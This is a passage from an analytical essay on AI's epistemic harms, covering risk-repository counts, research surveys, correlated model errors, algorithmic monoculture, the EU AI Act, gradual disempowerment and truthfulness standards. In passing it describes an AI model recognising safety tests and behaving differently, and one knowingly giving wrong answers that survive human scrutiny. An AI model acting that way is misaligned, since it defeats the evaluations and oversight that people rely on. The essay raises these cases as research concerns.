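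Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to improve safety by more than would have happened by default, but if AI forecasting improved mainly because general models did, much of the improvement would have come without safety researchers. Their contribution would be whatever they added to the models, and that does seem to matter. One of Metaculus's own simple bots, running on OpenAI's o1, came first in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. After surveying bot makers from an earlier tournament, Metaculus concluded that once everyone uses leading models, bot makers' choices about the software around the model matter much more.

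The objection also applies mainly to one of the two aims, better forecasting for leaders, which requires better prediction. Protecting the public's reasoning often does not require it. For example, a researcher could measure how often ten popular assistants give the same wrong answer about lead in water, and how many people believe it, without making the assistants more capable.

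## How often risk lists and research agendas include epistemic harm

Researchers have counted how often risk lists and published AI research cover epistemic harm, meaning damage to the way people or whole societies form beliefs. Most risk lists include it in some form, but it accounts for only a percent or two of the research on generative AI at leading companies and universities. Both results depend a good deal on what the researchers chose to include in their counts.

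### Building the AI Risk Repository

In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched a large academic database and seven preprint servers for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. Two reviewers screened the results using software that learned from their decisions and ranked the most promising papers first. They planned to stop only once the software had found four key papers they already knew about. It found three but ranked the fourth several thousand places further down, so they switched to a different model, which found it almost immediately. They also followed up citations and asked experts what they had overlooked.

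The first version included 43 documents, and later recommendations brought the total to 74 by the March 2026 version. The team copied each risk as its source presented it. To sort the risks by type of harm, they started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and others and changed it wherever entries did not fit. The entries that most often did not fit were failures of AI systems, security weaknesses, and problems of competition and governance, so the team made room for them. The 2022 taxonomy already had a category for misinformation, so starting from it would not explain a finding that misinformation is less common than system failures.

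Two of the team's rules can affect how often epistemic harm is counted. They left out documents that covered only one category of risk, so a taxonomy devoted to misinformation or manipulation would not qualify. They also put each entry in only one category of harm, even if it fitted several.

Suppose a risk list warns that several chatbots might give a whole town the same wrong answer about lead in its water. A coder could file this under false information or under overreliance on AI, but not both. The category "pollution of information ecosystem" has a fitting name, but its definition concerns personalised misinformation that leaves people in separate "filter bubbles", whereas everybody in the town has been told the same thing. The coder would probably file the warning under false information, which would not distinguish it from a warning about one bad answer to one user.

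### What the lists include

The table gives the share of documents that mention each category at least once. The first and last rows are whole domains, and the others are subdomains.

| Category | 2024 version (43 documents) | 2026 version (74 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation (whole domain) | 44% | 47% |
| False or misleading information | 39% | 37% |
| Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | 12% | 16% |
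| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 41% | 51% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 24% | 33% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 27% | 34% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations (whole domain) | 76% | 78% |

The system failures domain has six subdomains and the misinformation domain has only two, so a document has more chances to count toward the 78% for system failures than toward the 47% for misinformation. Comparing subdomains is fairer. In the 2026 version, the average subdomain appears in about 35% of documents. False information, overreliance and loss of agency are all close to that average, while deliberate disinformation is unusually common. Pollution of the information ecosystem appears in just twelve documents, up from five in 2024. Only multi-agent risks and the welfare of AI systems appear less often.

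Slattery and colleagues also publish the codes for each document, which show how far the categories overlap. Of the 72 documents with risks that they could code, 56 fall under at least one of the five subdomains in the table. Without deliberate disinformation, the number is 48, or two-thirds. These totals are generous, since the five subdomains also include government surveillance, emotional attachment to chatbots and a single user's bad medical advice. Even so, risk lists often include epistemic harm, mostly as something that happens to individuals or that propagandists do.

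Risk lists also tend to mention epistemic harm briefly. Misinformation appears in nearly half of the documents but accounts for only 5% of the entries, compared with 26% for system failures. The five epistemic subdomains together account for about 17% of the entries.

### Who causes the harm

For each entry, Slattery and colleagues recorded whether the source attributed the harm to a human or an AI system, and whether it presented the harm as intentional. They used "Other" when the source was unclear, named another cause, or described a risk that fitted more than one option.

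| Subdomain | Human | AI | Other cause | Intentional | Unintentional | Other intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 4% | 87% | 9% | 9% | 58% | 32% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 72% | 11% | 17% | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 45% | 23% | 32% | 12% | 58% | 30% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 26% | 24% | 50% | 13% | 39% | 48% |
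| Pollution of information ecosystem | 23% | 36% | 41% | 5% | 36% | 59% |

Authors usually describe false information as something an AI system produces, most often by accident, so a developer can test the system for it. They usually describe disinformation as something people do on purpose, so a company can look for those people among its users.

No single cause predominates in the entries on pollution of the information ecosystem. The percentages are consistent with a subdomain of just 22 entries, nine of which would have "other" as both the cause and the intent. Coding one entry differently would then move a figure by nearly five percentage points, so the exact numbers should be given little weight. But the contrast with the 87% for false information is too large to be an accident of coding.

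Those nine entries are not necessarily vague. A filter bubble needs both a system that personalises the news and a reader who prefers agreeable news, so "other" may be the most accurate code. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks arise from people and AI systems interacting, and that assigning each one to a human or an AI simplifies this.

The simplification creates a practical problem. They suggest that regulators could address risks from human decisions through training requirements and risks from AI systems through technical standards. This advice would leave a regulator with nothing to apply to risks in the "other" column, which include half of the entries for loss of human agency.

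The entries also record when a harm occurs. Of those on ecosystem pollution, 77% place the harm after an AI system's release and none place it before. In the rest, the timing is mixed or unstated. Anyone studying this harm would therefore have to study AI in use.

### What the codes miss

Some documents discuss epistemic harm at length but have no code for it in the Repository. The Repository codes Critch and Russell's taxonomy under weapons and mass harm, competition between developers, governance failure, and AI systems that lack capability or robustness. It does not code the taxonomy under misinformation or human-computer interaction, even though the taxonomy's stories include an email feature that makes a population distrustful and an advice bot that gets groups of friends to abandon their jobs.

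The Repository quotes Critch and Russell, who list misinformation, along with pollution and mental illness, among the side effects that a company might tolerate for profit. The quotation appears in the Repository's description of competitive dynamics, so a count of misinformation risks would not include it.

This seems to be because Critch and Russell's headings are about who is accountable. Slattery and colleagues give "diffusion of responsibility", Critch and Russell's first type, as an example of a heading that does not match any narrower category of harm. This mismatch is one reason they built a separate taxonomy for causes.

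The codes a paper gets can depend on its headings as well as on the harms it discusses. Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 analysis has the codes for ecosystem pollution and loss of human agency, which match its "eroded epistemics" and "enfeeblement". The 2023 overview of catastrophic risks by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside has neither code, but it still discusses enfeeblement and the loss of any consensus on reality. These discussions appear under the headings of an AI race and malicious use, and the paper's codes include competitive dynamics and disinformation instead.

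The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report is coded as covering deliberate disinformation and influence, but not false information, pollution of the information ecosystem, overreliance or loss of agency.

*AI Alignment*, a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues, may not belong in the count at all. It covers research on making AI systems do what people intend, which doesn't require listing every harm that AI might cause, so omitting misinformation is not really a shortcoming. All three of its codes come under AI system failures, but one of them, for dangerous capabilities, also covers an AI system's ability to persuade and manipulate people. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a 2023 paper led by Toby Shevlane, has only two codes, and one of them is this same code. Neither document is among the 56 that mention epistemic harm, so that total may be too low.

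Other coding decisions also raise the numbers. A list receives the code for false information if it includes the risk that a chatbot might give someone the wrong dose for a medicine. This harm is serious but has little to do with how a society forms beliefs.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. They did not have two people independently extract the risks from each document, and a single reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary. The team has not tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes. It also excluded documents not written in English.

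Most importantly, the count does not measure how likely or how severe each risk is. The 78% for system failures shows that many authors thought of them, which is weak evidence that they are more dangerous than misinformation. The count also does not account for a document's influence. As of November 2025, the three most cited documents in the collection all include misinformation.

### How much research there is

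Publications are a better guide than risk lists to what researchers consider worth working on, because a paper takes months of work, while a list can mention a harm in one line. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, drawn from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability.

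They then searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers, including those outside the safety group, for words related to particular risks. They divided credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors, so if two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper.

| Words in title or abstract | University papers | Company papers | Share classed as safety research |
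|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, disinformation, spam, phishing | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Persuasion, sycophancy, addictive, reward hacking | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Hallucinations, factual errors, coding errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 | |

Misinformation and related topics account for about 1.2% of the total, and the persuasion group for about 0.4%. None of the persuasion group's 22 papers was about addiction to AI systems or relationships with them.

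Universities published a little over twice as many papers as companies overall but nearly seven times as many on misinformation, so companies devoted a much smaller share of their papers to it. Both devoted a similarly small share to persuasion and sycophancy, with sixteen papers from universities and six from companies. The company papers were cited 581 times in total, compared with 198 for the university papers.

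The hallucination row shows that companies published almost as much as universities on models that get facts wrong, a fault a developer can look for in a single model's answers. Companies published far less on false claims that circulate among people.

Most of the work on misinformation did not count as safety research. Strauss and colleagues defined safety research fairly broadly, covering policy as well as technical work and including systems already in use. But a paper counted only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "risk", "trust" or "bias" and a language model then classified it as being about safety. A paper on detecting fake news could be excluded just because it described the problem in other words. The 38% may therefore reflect vocabulary as much as any view about what safety research should include.

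Keyword searches also count irrelevant papers and miss relevant ones. The misinformation group includes work on ordinary spam filters. The persuasion group includes reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well in training. This often has nothing to do with anyone's beliefs. The search terms would miss studies of people losing skills by relying on AI, or of opinions growing more alike because people use the same assistant, so the figures leave out any such research.

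Strauss and colleagues also assigned each of the 1,178 safety papers to one of eight subjects. One was the effects of AI products on society, including persuasiveness and sycophancy. It remained a low priority for companies throughout the period, while their work on alignment and on testing and evaluation grew quickly. Several well-cited papers on sycophancy and persuasion were placed under alignment and other subjects, so Strauss and colleagues counted them separately. As with Hendrycks's two papers, the categories obscured existing work.

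The growth in testing did not help much with harms that appear after release. Strauss and colleagues used two AI models to review the testing papers and estimated that only 15% to 35% dealt substantively with systems in use. But the risk lists mostly place ecosystem pollution after release. This mismatch is probably more serious than the low count for any one keyword, because testing a model before release cannot show what happens once millions of people have it.

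The study covers eleven institutions, all known for building AI or for technical work on it. It includes a paper only if the title or abstract contains a term such as "language model" or "transformer", so it would normally exclude a political scientist's study of how voters come to believe rumours on social media. The figures also end in March 2025, and research on AI has changed a great deal since then. The figures are good evidence that leading AI institutions published little on epistemic harm up to that date, but poor evidence about the rest of academia.

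### Eighty company papers

An older, more detailed survey, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), collected the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found 80 and sorted them into eleven approaches, some of which had no papers.

The largest group, with 31 papers, was about making better use of human feedback in training. Another 19 papers tried to explain what happens inside a model, ten were about robustness, and nine evaluated models for dangerous capabilities. No approach was specifically about persuasion, public beliefs or people's dependence on AI. The closest by name was "honest AI", with three papers. It aims to get AI systems to report their own beliefs and reasoning accurately, mainly so that developers can detect harmful goals, though it might also improve public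 knowledge as a side effect.

The survey's scope made it very unlikely to find work on epistemic harm, so its results don't prove that the companies ignored the problem. Delaney and colleagues focused on how to develop AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. They explicitly excluded research on systems already in use and research on systemic safety, though they described both as potentially valuable. The 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and others was one of their main sources for the eleven approaches, but they left out its systemic safety area because it was outside their chosen topic.

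The other groups may also contain relevant work. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a 2024 Google DeepMind paper, tested persuasion and three other abilities, including cyberattacks, and found persuasion to be the greatest risk of the four. A scheme like this one, which gives each paper a single label, would put it under evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which again makes its connection to epistemic harm hard to see.

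Both surveys also miss work that companies do not publish. Delaney and colleagues mention commercial secrecy, security and the effort of writing a paper as possible reasons for not publishing. A company might, for example, measure every week how flattering its assistant is and never report the results. Outsiders could not learn from such work or check it, but its absence from the surveys does not mean that nobody is doing it.

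### Two agendas from 2025

Unlike counts of papers, which cover completed work, research agendas show what researchers intend to do. Two agendas from the spring of 2025 differ in how they treat harms to society.

Google DeepMind's approach, described earlier, names structural risks but concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues call structural risks "a much bigger category" than mistakes by AI systems, so they are not setting them aside as minor. They limit their approach to severe harm because researchers cannot wait to observe a harm that could be catastrophic before deciding what to do, and so need a different approach than for most other risks.

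This reasoning is hard to apply to epistemic harm. Such harm could build up slowly, which should leave time to observe it and respond, but a society with worsening judgement would struggle to notice the problem and agree on what to do about it.

The agenda does cover some epistemic harms. Its example of misalignment is an AI system that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong but that stand up to human scrutiny. Its plans for preventing misuse also include "societal readiness", which means using AI to strengthen society's defences in case dangerous abilities reach the wrong people. Its example is patching weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit them. If the danger were a highly persuasive AI system, the same logic would seem to support tools that help people recognise manipulation. Such tools would protect the public against a propagandist, but they would not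 address harm that arises without misuse.

The other agenda, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), came out of a conference in Singapore where more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed priorities for safety research. It divides technical safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It excludes research on policy.

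Harms to society appear in two parts of the agenda. Under risk assessment, it calls for ways to measure AI's real-world effects on misinformation, employment and privacy, through field tests and analysis of future risks. Song and colleagues describe assessing and forecasting effects on society as very challenging and as one of the most central goals of risk assessment. Under control, they propose "societal resilience research" to strengthen society's infrastructure, such as economic and security systems, so that it can adapt to the changes AI brings. The agenda therefore includes measuring AI's effect on misinformation, but it is less clear whether making the public harder to mislead would count as resilience research.

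Resilience is also a small part of the agenda, the last of 13 topics and about one page out of 24. Its inclusion is still significant because the agenda is restricted to technical work. Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of a technical agenda partly because those risks often require new norms or institutions. Song and colleagues used Google DeepMind's agenda as a source, and people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed in a personal capacity, but their agenda treats resilience as a technical subject. AI researchers evidently disagree about what counts as technical work.

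### Government institutes

The clearest exceptions to the general pattern may be outside companies and universities. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, works on societal resilience and on human influence, which includes how AI systems persuade people. It was already promoting systemic safety in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, and Delaney and colleagues cite it when they describe that area. Its agenda was also a source for the Singapore document, and several of its staff took part in the conference.

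An institute like this has no product to release and doesn't need to fit its work into a computer science conference. It can build a research programme around a harm to society without first deciding which model caused it. However, Strauss and colleagues counted papers from five companies and six universities, and Delaney and colleagues counted papers from three companies, so neither survey would include a study that the institute carried out alone.

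## Why tests of single models miss diffuse harm

In a typical safety test, evaluators give one model a set of prompts and mark each answer as a pass or a fail. A company might ask its assistant 1,000 questions about drinking water, fail any answer that would endanger someone who followed it, and release the assistant if at least 98% of the answers pass. Such tests are inexpensive, easy to repeat and good at finding dangerous answers. But Hendrycks and Mazeika distinguish the risks of an individual AI system from those of the organisation operating it and those of society as a whole, and a test like this covers only the individual system.

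Tests of single models can miss diffuse harm when the effect on each person is too small to detect, when many users share the same errors, when people pass the effects on to one another, or when the causes are spread over many companies.

### Effects too small to detect

Suppose an assistant describes tap water slightly less favourably than the evidence warrants. No single answer is bad enough to fail a test. The assistant's developer could still find the slant by comparing thousands of answers with neutral ones, but that would not show whether the slant changes what anyone thinks. The developer would need an experiment in which one group uses the slanted assistant, another uses a neutral one, and everyone then rates their trust in tap water from 0 to 100.

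Say the ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 20 points, and the slant lowers them by 0.2 points on average, or 0.01 standard deviations. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With d = 0.01, each group needs about 157,000 people. An experiment with 2,000 people per group could reliably detect only effects at least about nine times as large.

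Yet if 100 million people used the assistant, a shift of this size could move about 400,000 of them from above the midpoint of the scale to below it. This assumes that ratings follow a bell curve centred on the midpoint and that everyone shifts equally. If the average rating were one standard deviation from the midpoint, about 240,000 people would cross. Each of them has changed their mind very little, so the number matters only if something depends on which side they are on, such as a close vote on replacing the pipes.

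Experiments would need fewer people if researchers also asked for ratings beforehand. With a correlation of 0.8 between the earlier and later ratings, about 57,000 people per group would be enough. That is still far too many for most university laboratories, but a company with 100 million users could manage it.

### Errors that many users share

Individual errors do less damage to a group's judgement when they differ from person to person, because they tend to cancel out. Suppose N people each estimate the amount of lead in their water. Their errors average zero over many such estimates, each has standard deviation σ, and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. Then:

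Variance of the group's average error = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The formula comes from adding N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by N². As the group grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same. With a million people, the average is typically off by 0.001σ if their errors are independent, and by about 0.22σ, over 200 times as much, if the correlation is 0.05. A group of any size with that correlation can't do better than 20 people with independent errors. If the correlation varies between pairs of people, the average correlation takes the place of ρ.

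The Condorcet jury theorem also requires votes to be independent. The town's vote was almost never wrong when its 101 residents relied on their own clues. Suppose instead that they all ask the same assistant, which gives everyone the same answer and is right nine times in ten. Each resident is better informed than before, but the majority is now wrong in one town in ten. If only 21 residents follow the assistant and the rest rely on their own clues, the majority is still wrong in about one town in 40. A test of the assistant would show only that its answers are more accurate than the residents' clues.

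Using different assistants reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. They also made fewer errors, so this does not mean that less accurate models would be better for the public.

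*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure, with models that were wrong choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, although on 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. Some of this overlap probably comes from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which might mislead people too.

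*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. By the formula, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the typical error by only 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because Spiro measures error as the distance between the forecast and what happened. An event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if they have nothing else in common.

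Errors that models share damage public judgement only if people adopt those errors. Spiro looked for signs of this in human forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The human forecasts did not move detectably towards the models' forecasts, once Spiro allowed for a general movement towards the truth. But the study had only about 23% power to detect an effect of the size it estimated, so the result is weak evidence either way.

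Correlated errors can also distort safety tests, because companies often use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a grading model overrates models less accurate than itself, since it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse even if nothing unusual happens. This differs from the common comparison to planting a single crop, which does well until a disease arrives.

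In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. A firm can use its own reviewer, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

For example, suppose there is one outstanding applicant and two ordinary ones, whom every ranking places in random order relative to each other:

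| Where the outstanding applicant is ranked | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a firm's own reviewer | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| By the algorithm | 65% | 21% | 14% |

If both firms use the algorithm, the outstanding applicant gets a job unless the algorithm ranks her last, so she is hired 86% of the time. If both use their own reviewers, she misses out only if the first firm's reviewer prefers someone else (40%) and the second firm's reviewer then ranks the remaining ordinary applicant above her (27.5%). This happens 11% of the time, so she is hired 89% of the time.

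The firms will nevertheless choose the algorithm, because it gives each a better chance of hiring her whatever the other does. If the other firm uses the algorithm, a firm's chance is 43.0% with the algorithm and 42.7% with its own reviewer. If the other firm uses its own reviewer, the figures are 47.6% and 44.5%. Both firms therefore end up with a 43.0% chance, although each would have had 44.5% if both had used their own reviewers.

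Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the human reviewers are, some more accurate algorithm produces this result. The proof needs two main conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, a firm must do better on average when the competitor choosing before it is less accurate. The theorem doesn't cover every algorithm. A perfect one, for example, would do no harm, because the firms would hire the two best applicants.

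The welfare loss from monoculture may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on this loss for one kind of hiring market, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open whether this holds in other models.

A modest average loss can still be hard on some individuals. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, almost everyone would have received at least one interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants received none, though some of them may have been unsuitable.

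Two people can hold the same correct belief, whereas two firms cannot hire the same person. A public therefore benefits from variety in its beliefs only when people make different errors, because someone who has avoided a mistake can point it out to others.

### Feedback between people

A test prompt normally goes to a model outside any social setting, so the test cannot show what happens when users talk to each other. Suppose each person who changes their mind leads, on average, r others to do the same. If r stays constant and below 1, the total number of changed minds is 1/(1 − r) times the number the assistant changed directly, which is twice as many if r is 0.5 and ten times as many if r is 0.9. The formula assumes an unlimited population and leaves out people who talk their neighbours out of a mistake.

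Conversation also makes experiments harder. If users of a slanted assistant talk to people in the comparison group, opinions shift in both groups, and the difference between them understates the effect. Researchers could avoid this by assigning whole towns to one assistant or the other, but people in the same town tend to have similar opinions, so each additional participant adds less information. With 1,000 participants per town and a correlation of just 0.01 between ratings within a town, the earlier experiment would need about 1.7 million people in each group.

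A model's harmful effects can even feed back to improve its test score. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, employers use an algorithm that predicts whether a job applicant will be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some turn to theft. The police use the same predictions to decide whom to investigate, and the resulting arrests become new data for the algorithm. An evaluator who compared its predictions with later arrests could find the algorithm becoming more accurate as the harm grew.

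### Causes spread over many companies

The ten flattering assistants described earlier together misled 2 million people, but each would pass a test that stopped a release only if one assistant misled more than 500,000. Even if the experiments were large enough and let users talk to each other, no one would measure the total, because no company is responsible for it.

Different faults in different companies' assistants could together cause diffuse harm. If one assistant made people overconfident about medicine, another about money and a third about the law, the public might become less willing to consult experts in general. A company looking only at its own product would see at most a minor problem in one subject.

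### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also deals with models one at a time, applying the term "systemic risk" to general-purpose models such as those that run chatbots. The text published in 2024 defines it as a risk specific to such models' "high-impact capabilities" that can spread at scale and has a significant effect on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

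A model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can designate a model below that threshold based on other criteria, including its number of users.

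The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act mainly concern deadlines and the powers of supervisory authorities, and keep the Act's basic approach, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The European Parliament's *AI Act* summary, updated in October 2026, still describes the law as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities".

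Regulating individual models gives the Commission a specific company to hold to account. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that, under the code accompanying the AI Act, every provider must assign responsibility within the company for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. None of the four covers the combined effect of several providers' models.

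The definition mentions society as a whole, so a regulator could try to use it against harm to public reasoning. But flattery would be a difficult case because small models can flatter people too, which makes it hard to call the risk specific to high-impact capabilities. Each provider could also point out that its own share of the harm was modest.

### Limits for each model, like those for cars

Testing one product at a time can control diffuse harm, as vehicle emissions limits show. No single car causes a city's smog, and nobody can trace a case of asthma to a particular exhaust pipe. Regulators nevertheless reduce the harm by limiting how much pollution each type of car may emit per kilometre. They did the difficult research on air and health separately, so a testing station only has to measure the exhaust.

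Something similar could work for flattery. Researchers would first establish how an assistant's agreeing with mistaken users affects what people believe. A regulator would then limit how often an assistant may agree with a mistaken user, and each company could test its own model against that limit. If the number of people misled is proportional to the rate of flattery, halving that rate in all ten assistants would reduce the number from 2 million to 1 million, even though no company could detect its own effect on society.

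This approach works when different products' contributions to the harm roughly add up, a test of one product can measure its contribution, and the limit applies to all competitors. Products must also behave the same way in use as they do in the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during it, and a model that could recognise a safety test would create the same problem. Even accurate tests of each car do not limit how much people drive, so cities also measure air pollution. The equivalent for AI would be data on whole populations.

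Shared errors fit this approach less well, because correlation is a relationship between models. A regulator could put the same questions to every company's model and measure how much their errors overlap, but that would test the group rather than a single model. Making each model more accurate would still help. If the assistant in the water example were right 99 times in 100, the majority would be wrong in one town in 100 instead of one in ten, though towns where residents voted on their own independent clues would do even better.

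Feedback is the hardest to turn into a limit for each model, because the harm depends on who talks to whom. One attempt at such a limit is scope sensitivity, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to the number of copies running.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future through many small changes, without any AI system trying to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI takes over that work, companies need fewer employees and states rely less on their citizens. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, so ideas that are bad for people could spread more easily. Losing control in one area makes losing it in the others more likely. Throughout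 this process, every AI system might do what its owner asked and so pass a test of whether it follows instructions.

Critch and Russell had told a similar story in 2023. Companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, and the automated companies increasingly trade with one another. Products become cheaper and life improves for a while. Eventually the companies no longer need people as workers or customers, and they use up farmland and drinking water before anyone can agree on how to stop them.

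In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that all of humanity would lose control this way if AI systems were well aligned, because people would still own the capital, receive the income from it, and influence which ideas succeed through their choices as consumers. Davidson guesses that two other outcomes are each about ten times as likely as everyone losing power despite aligned AI: power becoming concentrated among a few people, or the AI systems turning out to be misaligned after all.

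Part of this disagreement is about what alignment would achieve. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors replied that people might be unable to solve collective problems even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative. Countries in an arms race could each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still not reach a settlement, because the diplomats might also be better at making threats. The co-author was unsure, and thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

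Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' argument includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. People who are losing jobs or influence may organise, and governments may change course. This is a fair criticism of any prediction that the decline would continue unopposed, but opposition can also fail or come too late. The essay *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions the argument's starting point. If institutions serve people less well today than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, there is less for AI to erode, but people also have less to rely on to correct the damage.

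Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, so much of the work can wait until the problem is better understood. This argument is more convincing for jobs and wages, which many governments measure every month, than for collective epistemics, which could decline for years before anyone had data showing it.

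## Truthfulness research and what it leaves out

A false statement is one of the few harms to public knowledge that evaluators can detect by testing a single model, because they can check it against a reliable source without studying its readers. This probably helps explain why AI companies have published more on factual errors than on misinformation.

Many safety researchers also care about false statements because they fear that an advanced AI system with harmful goals would deceive the people overseeing it. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues that people could more easily stop such a system from doing harm if it answered their questions truthfully. The paper also suggests that truthfulness is a clearer and narrower goal than alignment, and might be a useful step towards it. A researcher who mainly worries about deceptive AI may therefore do work that also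 helps the public.

### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues propose a stricter standard for AI systems than for people. Laws against lying often require proof that the speaker meant to deceive or that the lie did harm. But it is hard to say what an AI system intends, and tracing the harm from one statement is expensive. Evans and colleagues would instead require AI systems to avoid negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such.

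Suppose a laboratory mixes up its samples and wrongly reports that a town's water is free of lead. An assistant that repeats the report says something false but isn't negligent, because all the available evidence supported the claim. If the laboratory has since published a correction and the assistant can search the web, repeating the first result would be negligent.

Two kinds of institution would apply the standard. Certifiers would test a system before its release, and adjudicators would rule on statements people challenged afterwards. Either could be a government agency, a private body or something decentralised like Wikipedia. A company whose system kept producing negligent falsehoods might lose its certificate.

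The obvious danger is that someone captures these institutions. Evans and colleagues describe how political actors might appoint sympathetic judges to decide what counts as true. Later judges might treat these rulings as precedents, or rely on AI systems that had passed the earlier judges' tests, so the bias could last long after those actors had gone.

To reduce this danger, Evans and colleagues would let AI systems make almost any claim with suitable caveats. A system could say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They would also have adjudicators rely more on evidence than on precedent, and perhaps have several adjudicating bodies, although that would give political interests more bodies to try to capture. They point out that the rules would not restrict human speech, which limits the damage. That was more reassuring in 2021 than it is now,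 when hundreds of millions of people use AI systems every week, and it doesn't settle who should decide what is true.

### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

A system is truthful if it avoids false statements, and honest if it says what it represents as true, even if that is false. It is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often it is right.

Suppose a town's water contains lead, but a laboratory mistakenly reports that it is clean. An assistant that says the water contains lead only to sell filters has made a truthful statement, even if its information suggests the water is clean. An assistant that repeats the laboratory's mistake is honest, although what it says is false. An assistant that gives a 70% chance of lead in each of 100 towns is calibrated if about 70 of them have it.

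A calibrated system can still be seriously deceptive. Evans and colleagues imagine a system that assigns a probability of 90% to each of nine obvious truths and one obvious falsehood. Nine of the ten are true, so the system is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who trusts it will be badly wrong about the falsehood, which could be the only statement that matters.

They also think honesty would be a weaker standard than truthfulness. To judge honesty, evaluators would need to know what a system believes, which is hard to establish, and the idea of belief may not make sense for some systems. Training that rewarded both honesty and a convenient falsehood might also teach a system to believe the falsehood.

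### TruthfulQA and what became of it

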